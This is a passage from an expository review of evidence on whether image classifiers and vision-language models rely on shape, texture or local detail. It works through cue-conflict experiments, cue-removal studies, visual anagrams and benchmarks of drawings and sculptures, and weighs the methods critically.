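The first term compares the new picture's features $\hat F$ with those of the cat at every position, which keeps the contours in place. The second compares the new picture's Gram matrices, which discard position, with those of the elephant skin. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms.

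The program made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 pictures. The analysis left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same, because their shape and texture did not conflict. People saw each picture for either 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives different figures in different places), followed by a patch of noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

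If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Suppose a network names the shape in 150 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture in 530 and some other category in 520. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22%, because the 520 other answers don't count. A network that guessed at random would score about 50%, because it would name the shape and the texture equally often.

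| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks, including GoogLeNet from the 2014 comparison, classified the images by texture more often than by shape. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact did the same, as did a ResNet-101 trained on a different photograph collection. When Geirhos and colleagues told a second group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

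The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but a network might fail on a silhouette only because it was not trained on any. Cue-conflict pictures have the advantage of more natural image statistics. They are still strange pictures, and later work has found several problems with them.

### What the stylised pictures contain

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, including the originally white background. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours the texture in any network that adds up evidence over positions. Suppose the cat's shape occupies 15 of the 49 cells in the final grid and contributes a local score of 3 in each, while the elephant skin contributes a score of 1 in all 49. After averaging, the cat scores 45/49 and the elephant 49/49, so the network classifies the image as an elephant, although the evidence for the cat is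 three times as strong in the cells the cat occupies. If the elephant skin appeared only inside the cat's outline, the elephant's score would fall to 15/49.

Doshi and colleagues tested this by removing the texture outside the object. Shape bias, adjusted for how well each model recognises shapes, rose substantially across 86 models without any change to the models themselves. The rise was as large as the one ordinary networks get from training on stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had already found a smaller texture bias when they filled silhouettes with textures and left the background white. Removing the background texture also makes the outline much easier to see, so part of the increase may come from better shape evidence rather than weaker texture evidence. In either case, the 22% shape bias for ResNet-50 applies to pictures with texture throughout the image.

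The textures also contain local shapes. A picture of many clocks, for example, contains dials and hands, and some of these remain after style transfer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compared how well models recognise each class in stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. Classes whose shape was easy to recognise in the stylised pictures were also easy to recognise in edge drawings, but not in silhouettes. Recognition of the stylised textures was also partly related to recognition of pure shapes. A model may therefore rely on a small shape for an answer counted as "texture", or on a few local edges for one counted as "shape".

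Many cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these pictures. The participants named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, and they agreed with one another much less about the textures. Nearly everyone in the original study had recognised the texture pictures before style transfer, so the transfer must have made the textures harder to recognise.

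The human score of 96% probably does reflect a preference for shape, but a smaller one than a comparison with 50% would suggest, because an observer with no preference can also score above 50%. If an observer recognises 78% of shapes and 42% of textures, independently of each other, and picks at random when it recognises both, it will answer with the shape in 62% of pictures and with the texture in 26%, which gives a shape bias of 71%.

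Burgert and colleagues add that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have led people to look for outlines. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with words instead of icons. The icons can't explain the networks' answers, because the networks weren't shown them.

### What the ratio hides

Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. The score can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. A network that names 20% of shapes and 60% of textures has a shape bias of 25%. If its texture recognition falls to 20% and its shape recognition stays the same, its shape bias doubles to 50%.

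Convolutional networks often recognize neither the shape nor the texture in a cue-conflict picture. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all their classes, the top guess matched the shape in only 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to the 16 categories, which can turn a network's second or third choice into its answer, raised these figures to 20% and 30%. But the restriction hardly changes ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22% with it and a little under 20% without it.

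The REFINED-BIAS benchmark shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass" and "iPod", and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as "strawberry" and "cheetah". To make a shape picture, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. The pictures come from 6,000 photographs. People recognise 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

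The score for each cue depends on where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all classes. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for picture $i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A first place therefore counts 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 (0.50 when calculated from the sensitivities they list), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

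| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| AlexNet | 167 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |
| Inception-v3 | 1,311 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50% |

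BagNet, which can't combine distant parts, recognises textures very well but barely recognises outlines, as expected if the benchmark works. Among convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rises with the size of the receptive field (a rank correlation of 0.94), while texture sensitivity falls. Kim and colleagues suggest that a wide receptive field helps a network combine the parts of an object. Networks with wider fields also tend to be deeper and more accurate, so field size may not be the cause.

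In the last column, Inception-v3 shows no texture bias even on the original pictures, although it trained on the same photographs as the others. AlexNet's shape bias is 26% here but 42.9% in the original study, perhaps because the two teams used different trained copies or combined the class scores differently. This 17-point gap between two measurements of the same design is a reason not to read much into small differences.

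I would not take the 0.49 as proof that ResNet-50 is neutral between shape and texture, because the neutral point depends on which classes and pictures the researchers chose. The benchmark compares outlines of objects like hourglasses with surfaces of objects like strawberries, and the results became inconsistent when the researchers used less distinctive classes. The separate sensitivities do show that ResNet-50 can often recognise an object from contours alone, so its texture answers on stylised pictures don't mean that it has learned nothing about shape.

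### Removing one cue at a time

A network that prefers texture when texture and shape conflict might still classify ordinary photographs well without texture. Burgert and colleagues measured networks' dependence on a cue by removing it from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and recording how much accuracy remained.

The experiment disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide. To disrupt local shape, it used a 6-by-6 grid with pieces about 37 pixels wide. A bilateral filter disrupted texture by smoothing small variations in brightness while mostly preserving strong edges. Turning the pictures grey removed the colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of categories, with a button for "not clear".

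| Accuracy kept after disrupting | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
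| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, but only 28% after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The finer shuffling also hurt people's accuracy most, but much less than it hurt the network's. People lost almost no accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffling destroyed the outline, so even if they prefer shape when it conflicts with texture, they don't necessarily need an object's overall shape to tell a cat from a truck.

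The figure of 28% is compatible with BagNet's success on small patches, because a network that needed only local evidence would also do much worse after the finer shuffling. The 6-by-6 grid cuts the image into 37-pixel pieces, and only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches that BagNet-33 would use avoid the seams. With the 3-by-3 grid, about 44% of them remain intact.

The choice of photographs may exaggerate the contrast between texture and local shape. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. These probably contain several good cues, so losing one does little harm. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still did more harm, both on average and in 88% of the classes, but the loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as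 on the selected photographs. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, while stingrays and bath towels depended unusually heavily on texture.

The scoring rule also affects the results. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues counted the most probable category instead, the figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and the one for texture from 80% to 84%.

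Shuffling also creates straight edges that don't belong to any object. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the borders between shuffled pieces onto the intact picture. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on intact pictures with the borders added and 7% on fully shuffled ones. The borders alone caused about half of the loss, though they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91% and 35%, so the borders affected it much less.

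Modern training raised ResNet-50's score on the fully shuffled pictures from 7% to 34%. This training includes erasing rectangles and pasting in pieces of other pictures, which may get a network used to artificial edges. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain, because the modern version scored 55% on the pictures with added borders, almost the same as the standard one.

The most serious problem is that the shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter did of the texture. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffling left 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

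Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how far apart the 16 categories lie compared with the spread within each category. If this ratio is $J_{\text{clean}}$ for the original pictures and $J$ for the altered ones, the damage is

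$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues removed texture by blurring the pictures and disrupted shape by warping them smoothly. When the two changes damaged the pictures equally, all five convolutional networks they tested were less accurate after blurring than after warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

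The correction is imperfect because equal damage to hand-designed features need not mean equal damage to the features a network has learned. Blurring also affects more than texture. In a typical setting it left only 57% of the agreement between the original and altered contours, so it weakens eyes and whiskers as well as fur. Warping bends the outline but leaves most small parts recognisable. The result is good evidence that networks need fine detail more than an undistorted outline, but it can't separate the effect of fine texture from that of local shape.

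The balance between cues also depends on the training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite photographs and on medical images. Removing texture greatly reduced performance on all five satellite collections, where classes such as farmland look like textures. On the medical images, colour mattered most in four of the five collections, and the fifth was greyscale. The same architecture relied on different cues after different training, so its reliance on a particular cue can't be a fixed property of convolution.

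### The same pieces in two arrangements

Visual anagrams rearrange the same 16 pieces of an image to show a different object, for example turning a wolf into an elephant. Because they remove nothing, they avoid the problem of comparing filtered images with shuffled ones.

Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, their program uses the generator to compute a correction that would make the current picture more like a wolf. It also shuffles the 16 pieces, computes a second correction that would make the shuffled picture more like an elephant, and puts the pieces of that correction back in the original order. It applies both corrections to the picture. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf before shuffling and like an elephant after it.

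ResNet-50's score of 16.7% understates how often it named single pictures correctly, because solving a pair requires two correct answers. If the answers were independent, the score would correspond to 41% of single pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. The best models, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, came close to the human score by solving 77.8% of pairs, which corresponds to 88% of single pictures under the same assumption. Transformers that learned from captions or without any labels ranked highest among the 86 models.

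The top models had two advantages besides sensitivity to arrangement. They were trained on far more varied pictures than those in ImageNet, so the painted style was probably closer to their training data. SigLIP also compared each picture directly with the names of the nine animals, whereas most other models' answers had to be derived from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A test on single paintings with no second arrangement would show how much these advantages matter.

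Blocking some of a transformer's attention tests more directly whether arrangement is involved. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2, one of the high scorers. When they blocked middle-layer attention between patches more than one or two steps apart, the score fell sharply. Blocking attention to the nearest patches instead had little or no effect, so the model must be combining information from distant parts of the picture.

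Shape bias and anagram scores measure related but different abilities, with a correlation of 0.64 across the models. The anagram score better predicted how much a model relies on the object instead of the background (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias) and its accuracy on noisy pictures (0.81, compared with 0.62).

These experiments are stronger evidence that ResNet-50 and older networks depend heavily on local structure than that they have a general preference for texture. The texture preference found with cue-conflict pictures varies with the amount of texture in the background, and it disappears on a benchmark that shows the cues separately. ResNet-50 does badly whenever an experiment destroys small-scale structure, whether by shuffling small pieces or by blurring. It also fails most tests in which only the large-scale arrangement can give the answer. Local structure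 includes both textures, such as fur, and small parts, such as eyes, and no experiment so far has cleanly separated the two.

### Transformers, CLIP and vision-language models

A vision transformer can relate any two patches in its first layer, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it rely more on overall shape than a convolutional network does. Burgert and colleagues found that the transformer resembled a ResNet-50 with modern training under every kind of removal. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blurring and warping, but the networks in such comparisons differ in training method as well as design. On the anagrams, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels did only slightly better than ResNet-50. Being able to relate distant patches evidently doesn't ensure that a network learns to use their arrangement.

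Training with language seems to make a larger difference. CLIP behaved most like people when Burgert and colleagues removed cues, and two related models rank highest on the anagrams. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted their answers on small cue-conflict pictures from texture towards shape. Captions may help because they describe things at a level where surface detail matters less. But DINOv2, which was trained without captions, also does well on the anagrams, so language can't be the only way to make models rely more on shape.

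In a vision-language model, the language model also affects whether the answer depends more on shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that these models are more shape-biased than their image encoders, and that the wording of the prompt can shift some of them towards shape or texture within a limited range. For the wording to have this effect, the encoder must pass on some information about both cues.

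*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven other conflicts and to current open models. One of these conflicts, which bears on the difference between overall form and fine detail, combines the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another. The coarse part consists of patterns that repeat at intervals of about 13 pixels or more in a 448-pixel image. People named the coarse object in 79.5% of their answers, and three of the models did so in 44% to 60% of theirs.

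| Model | Coarse object, neutral prompt | Coarse object, prompt asks for it | Fine object, neutral prompt | Fine object, prompt asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 39.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 58.2% |

These models therefore still give more weight to fine detail than people do. This does not by itself show a texture bias, because fine detail also includes sharp outlines. Another test used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a position. Gavrikov and colleagues combined the strengths from one picture, which are a crude form of texture, with the positions from another. The models in the table named the object from the picture that supplied the positions more than 99% of the time, and people did so 97.4% of the time.

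Prompts changed the models' answers much more for some conflicts than for others. When a picture had one object on the left and another on the right, asking for either side produced the requested answer almost every time. Asking for text laid over an object worked in more than 98% of cases. But asking for the coarse or the fine object shifted the answers by only 7 to 14 percentage points, and giving the models solved examples hardly helped with any conflict.

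To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each cue from the visual tokens. Several of the cues that prompts had done little to bring out were hard to identify this way, so the language model had little information about them to use. The researchers then added a few learned tokens to the image encoder without changing its weights. With these tokens, models gave the requested answer in 87% to 99% of cases for coarse versus fine detail and for foreground versus background, compared with at most 68% when the same models were given prompts instead. The encoders could therefore extract these cues from the picture, but did not normally pass them on in a form the language model could use.

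## Why drawings, paintings and statues are misclassified

A statue combines the shape of one thing with the surface of another, like the images of cats with elephant skin used in experiments. If networks rely on texture, they should often misclassify statues. GoogLeNet's six errors on abstract representations in 2014 only weakly support this prediction, because the examples that Russakovsky and colleagues describe, such as the robotic scorpion and the child's shadow, have little in common except that none is an ordinary photograph of the labelled object.

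### What each medium changes

| Medium | What it usually keeps | What it changes or removes |
|---|---|---|
| Statue | Solid shape, shadows, small parts such as eyes and claws | Material and colour |
| Glass figurine | Solid shape | Material and colour; adds reflections and visible edges inside the object |
| Toy | Main parts and their order | Proportions and material |
| Painting | Colour, shading, often the scene | Fine surface detail, which brush marks replace |
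| Line drawing | Contours | Colour, shading and surface |
| Silhouette | Outline | Everything inside the outline |

These differences help separate the competing explanations. If a network relies on small local shapes, a statue with detailed eyes and claws should be easier to classify than a silhouette. If the problem is unfamiliar image statistics, training on drawings of lions should also help with drawings of tigers, but it should not help if the training set just lacks certain drawings. Lost signal can't explain many of these errors, since enlarging renditions corrects far fewer errors than enlarging photographs does.

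### When an answer counts as wrong

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction that ImageNet's annotators received: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Under that rule, a drawing of a lion is not an example of "lion", and training gave the network no reason to call it one. The correct label for a stone lion is less clear, because a photograph of a statue is still a photograph. Most people would call it a statue, but ImageNet has no class for statues, so "lion" is the best answer available. If the lion stands on a pedestal, "pedestal" would also be defensible, since ImageNet has a class for it.

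A few ImageNet classes mix objects with depictions. "Triceratops" includes many renditions because the animal is extinct. A network therefore has to learn to label models and drawings as "triceratops", while its training images for "lion" include almost no depictions.

Researchers also find it hard to sort pictures into photographs and renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts them mainly by surface texture. A picture that preserves fine texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. A sculpture with real objects around it goes into a third category, "ambiguous". Under these rules a detailed bronze horse might not count as a rendition, so experiments that use the rules mostly cover flat pictures.

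We therefore learn most from a wrong answer for a depiction when the answer matches nothing in the picture, as with "web site". "Water jug" for a glass swan at least gets the material right.

### Glass figurines and re-textured objects

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found both kinds of answer in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They collected pictures from the web with shapes that people recognise easily, and had AlexNet and VGG-19 classify them into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

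One test used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31. Its labels for an aeroplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". The new surface usually disrupted recognition of the shape without leading the network to name the object the surface came from.

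Five shape answers and four texture answers give a shape bias of 56% when scored as in the cue-conflict experiment, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16 on the stylised pictures. One possible reason is that the texture here stopped at the outline, but nine answers are too few to rely on. VGG-19 gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that sofas and guitars come in many colours and materials, so their surfaces are a poor guide in training, while a leopard's coat hardly varies and its outline changes with every pose.

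The glass figurines come closest to statues. Ten were animals and ten were man-made objects, and all but one stood against a plain background. Neither network's first choice was right for any figurine. VGG-19 placed the correct class in its top five for two, a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet did so for none. The errors included labeling the polar bear a can opener, the fox a chain and the goose a web site. The grand piano result may have been luck, because VGG-19 failed on all five other glass pianos that Baker and colleagues tried.

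There was almost no background, so it can't explain these errors. The figurines kept the animals' solid shape, which makes them good evidence that these two networks could not use that shape when the surface didn't look like the animal's. But results on glass figurines probably exaggerate how badly the networks would do on stone or bronze. Light passes through glass, and reflections add bright edges inside the figurine's outline that don't match any part of the animal. An opaque statue has ordinary shading, and its eyes and claws look more like a real animal's.

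### Outlines and silhouettes

Line drawings have no misleading surfaces, but the networks classified them no better. Baker and colleagues tested 40 outlines, and neither network's first choice was right for any of them. VGG-19 had the correct class in its top five for two. Thin dark lines on white paper look like an envelope, and VGG-19 had "envelope" in its top five for 19 of the drawings. It had "corkscrew" there for 15, so its answers depended more on the medium than on the object.

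VGG-19 gave the correct class a probability below 0.1% for 28 of the 40 outlines. Baker and colleagues describe this as below chance, which makes the failure look worse than it was. The probabilities of the 1,000 classes average 0.1%, but a few classes usually have most of the probability, so nearly all the others fall below the average. The correct class ranked 328th on average, while a random ranking would put it near 500th, so some faint information about the objects may have survived.

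VGG-19 ranked the correct class in its top five for 20 of 40 filled silhouettes, and first for 12. When Baker and colleagues reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, the correct class was in the top five for 3, although the contours were identical.

A single filter shows how an outline can differ from a silhouette for a network. Take the edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, and write 0 for black and 1 for white. Along a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a silhouette, or a line two pixels wide, it gives

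$$\begin{aligned}
\text{silhouette:}\quad & 0,0,0,1,1,1 \;\to\; 0,\,1,\,1,\,0\\
\text{outline:}\quad & 1,1,0,0,1,1 \;\to\; -1,\,-1,\,1,\,1
\end{aligned}$$

The network replaces the negative values with zero, but a second channel with the opposite weights produces positive values in the same places. The line therefore activates both channels, while the silhouette activates only one. Later layers receive a pair of opposite edges all along the contour, which in photographs usually comes from a thin object such as a wire. This fits some of the errors, such as "hook" and "safety pin". Baker and colleagues likewise suspect that the networks sometimes treat the line itself as the object. This can't explain all the results, because VGG-19 classified two outlines correctly, a beer bottle and a coffee mug.

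VGG-19 also did worse when the silhouettes were not black. The correct label was in its top five for only 7 of the 40 figures when they were white on black, and for 9 when they were red on white. Colouring the cannon red brought "fire engine" into the top five. White figures on black are photographic negatives of black figures on white, and the small networks that Hosseini and colleagues trained on digits and traffic signs also failed on negatives. VGG-19 may do better on black figures because photographers sometimes shoot objects against the light, so the training set contains a few near-silhouettes.

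### Two readings of the silhouette results

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They report that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape in a way that matches human judgements, even for small differences that people find important, such as whether two edges are parallel. One of their tests used a standard set of coloured, shaded drawings of everyday objects. According to Baker and colleagues' summary, the networks classified 80 to 90% of these drawings correctly, but only about 70% when the colour was removed and about 40% when the drawings were reduced to silhouettes.

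Networks trained on photographs classified most of the drawings correctly as long as there was colour and shading inside the lines, so the fact that an object is drawn doesn't by itself prevent them from recognising it. Their accuracy fell in steps as the colour and shading disappeared.

The two groups report similar results on silhouettes but disagree about what they mean. VGG-19's first choice was right for 30% of Baker and colleagues' silhouettes, and the right answer was among its top five choices for 50%, compared with the earlier score of 40%. A black silhouette shows only an object's contour, so a network with no information about shape could not reach 40%. But people recognise nearly all of the silhouettes. Baker and colleagues then asked which aspect of the contour the network was using.

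Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and rearranged their parts, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most local edges. VGG-19 still had the correct class in its top five for five of the six. Ten people who saw each picture for a second named 23% of the scrambled objects and 97% of the intact ones. The researchers then kept the overall shape but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. People recognised these silhouettes easily, but VGG-19 no longer did. Its errors on ordinary silhouettes also suggest that it relies more on local edges than on overall shape. For example, it mistook a bear drawn with straight segments for a warplane, which resembles the bear only in having straight edges and a few short curves.

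Baker and colleagues conclude that networks have access to local shape but no access to global shape. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, repeats this conclusion a little more cautiously. The claim about local shape is well supported and agrees with the shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues. The claim about global shape seems too strong, because the correct class was on average 2.26 times as probable when the parts were in their proper places. The test also used only six objects, and a sawtooth edge adds strong fine detail that no photograph of a camel contains, which could disturb a network whether it relied on local or global shape.

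### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Larger benchmarks make up for the small numbers but are less controlled. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, about 50,000 sketch-like pictures that match ImageNet's validation set in classes and size. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid workers picked out the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students checked them again. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures of 200 classes, including line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

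ImageNet-R mostly avoids the stone-lion problem, in which a model names the medium instead of the object depicted. Models choose only among its 200 classes, and none of these is a kind of artwork. The dataset also excludes easily confused breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so most errors are mix-ups between clearly different classes.

Taesiri and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy at about 23% on ImageNet-Sketch and 35% on ImageNet-R. These figures aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R has 200. On photographs, ResNet-50 scores 76% with the 1,000 classes and 92% with the 200, so it keeps roughly 30% of its accuracy on sketches and just under 40% on ImageNet-R. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, with the same accuracy on photographs, reaches 27% and 41%. CLIP, also with about the same accuracy on photographs, reaches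 58% and 88%. Replacing convolution with attention makes little difference on these tests, whereas something about CLIP improves accuracy substantially.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a single accuracy for all the media in ImageNet-R, so their result doesn't show whether ResNet-50 does better on sculptures than on embroidery. Results by medium are available for PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. In *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, Boulton and Hall (2019) took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on three of the four media and tested it on the fourth.

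| Medium left out of the further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 88.1% |
| Cartoons | 65.7% |
| Paintings | 61.2% |
| Sketches | 56.0% |

The result for photographs is not a fair comparison, because AlexNet had already been trained on over a million photographs. The other rows show that training on some kinds of depiction carries over only weakly to a new kind. AlexNet misclassified 44% of the sketches, even though there were only seven classes and two of the three training media were depictions.

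Boulton and Hall then fixed the weights of the last layer at random values and trained only the layers below it. Average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.0%, which is about the same as one specialised method for coping with new media and 2.6 points below another. They conclude that the problem lies in the features rather than in how the last layer separates the classes, and that the features need to represent structure. The experiment supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, because they never varied how much structure the features contain.

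Paintings contain enough information to identify the objects in them. Boulton and Hall cite a study by Crowley and Zisserman in which a program searched paintings for 11 kinds of object. 98% of its top five results were correct when it was trained on paintings, compared with 66% when it was trained on photographs.

### What more photographs and more renditions do

CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in many ways, but its training pictures are the most obvious possible explanation. ImageNet's annotators missed some renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a program to tell photographs from renditions, and it classified 1.2% of ImageNet's training set as renditions, or about 15 pictures per class. With a stricter threshold, the share was 0.4%. These few pictures seem to have had no effect, because versions of ResNet-50 trained without them did about as well on renditions as versions trained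 on equally large samples of the full set. In LAION, a web collection of the kind used to train CLIP, an estimated 8 to 14% of pictures are renditions.

Training on more photographs barely helps. Hendrycks and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one first trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. The extra training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 37.2%. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, improved from 42.5% to 75.8% after training on Instagram pictures. But people post plenty of drawings, cakes and tattoos on Instagram, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they can't tell whether the kinds of pictures in ImageNet-R are new to a network trained there.

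Part of the gap has other causes. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs with strong artificial distortions and no added renditions, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 46.8%. The gain closed about a fifth of the gap between photographs and renditions, which suggests that unfamiliar image statistics contribute to it. Backgrounds matter less, since training with altered backgrounds added roughly 2 to 6 points in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021).

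### Filtering CLIP's training data

The Instagram comparison changes the number, labels and variety of the pictures at once. Mayilvahanan and colleagues designed a more controlled comparison. They removed near-duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million captioned pictures, and labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used 13,000 of the labelled pictures to train their sorting programs and the rest to tune and check them. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the pictures assigned to a group in the tuning set belonged there, and discarded uncertain pictures. This produced separate collections of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

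They trained the same small CLIP model from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million pictures each. They also used the sorting programs to clean the tests, because about 2% of ImageNet-R's pictures and about 5% of ImageNet-Sketch's were natural images. The accuracies below are averages over five cleaned sets of photographs and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
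|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions and slightly more accurate on photographs. Its captions, training method and millions of examples were not enough for it to generalize from photographs to drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4 to 45 million pictures, the ratio between the first and last rows stayed about the same, so more photographs are unlikely to close the gap.

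An accuracy of 17.8% is still well above guessing, so some of what the model learned from photographs evidently transfers. How much transfers is uncertain, because the filter was strict but imperfect and probably left a few drawings among the photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not check that the two collections cover the same objects. If people draw dragons and pirates more often than they photograph them, the model trained only on photographs may have lacked examples of some classes as well as examples of drawings.

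### One medium at a time

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which classes the models saw in training. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on captioned ImageNet photographs and pictures from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six media. They tested the models on 15 of these classes, including lion, axe, banana and traffic light. Every model had seen photographs of the 15 classes and had to choose from all 345, so guessing would score 0.3%.

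| Test medium | Photographs only | Four other media added | Test medium added, all classes | First as a share of last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 45.5% | 75% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 55% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.5% | 55% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 50.3% | 39% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 56.0% | 1% |

The last column adjusts for some media being harder than others even with training. A model trained only on photographs reached three quarters of the attainable accuracy on paintings, two fifths on sketches and almost none on quick drawings, which are doodles of a few lines. The model did better on media that keep more of an object's surface, as in the silhouette tests. This is the expected result if networks rely on texture and local detail. But unfamiliar image statistics could produce much the same order, because the media that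 remove the surface also look least like photographs.

This design scored 56% on quick drawings, so it can identify an object from a few crude lines. The model trained only on photographs had learned nothing it could apply to these drawings.

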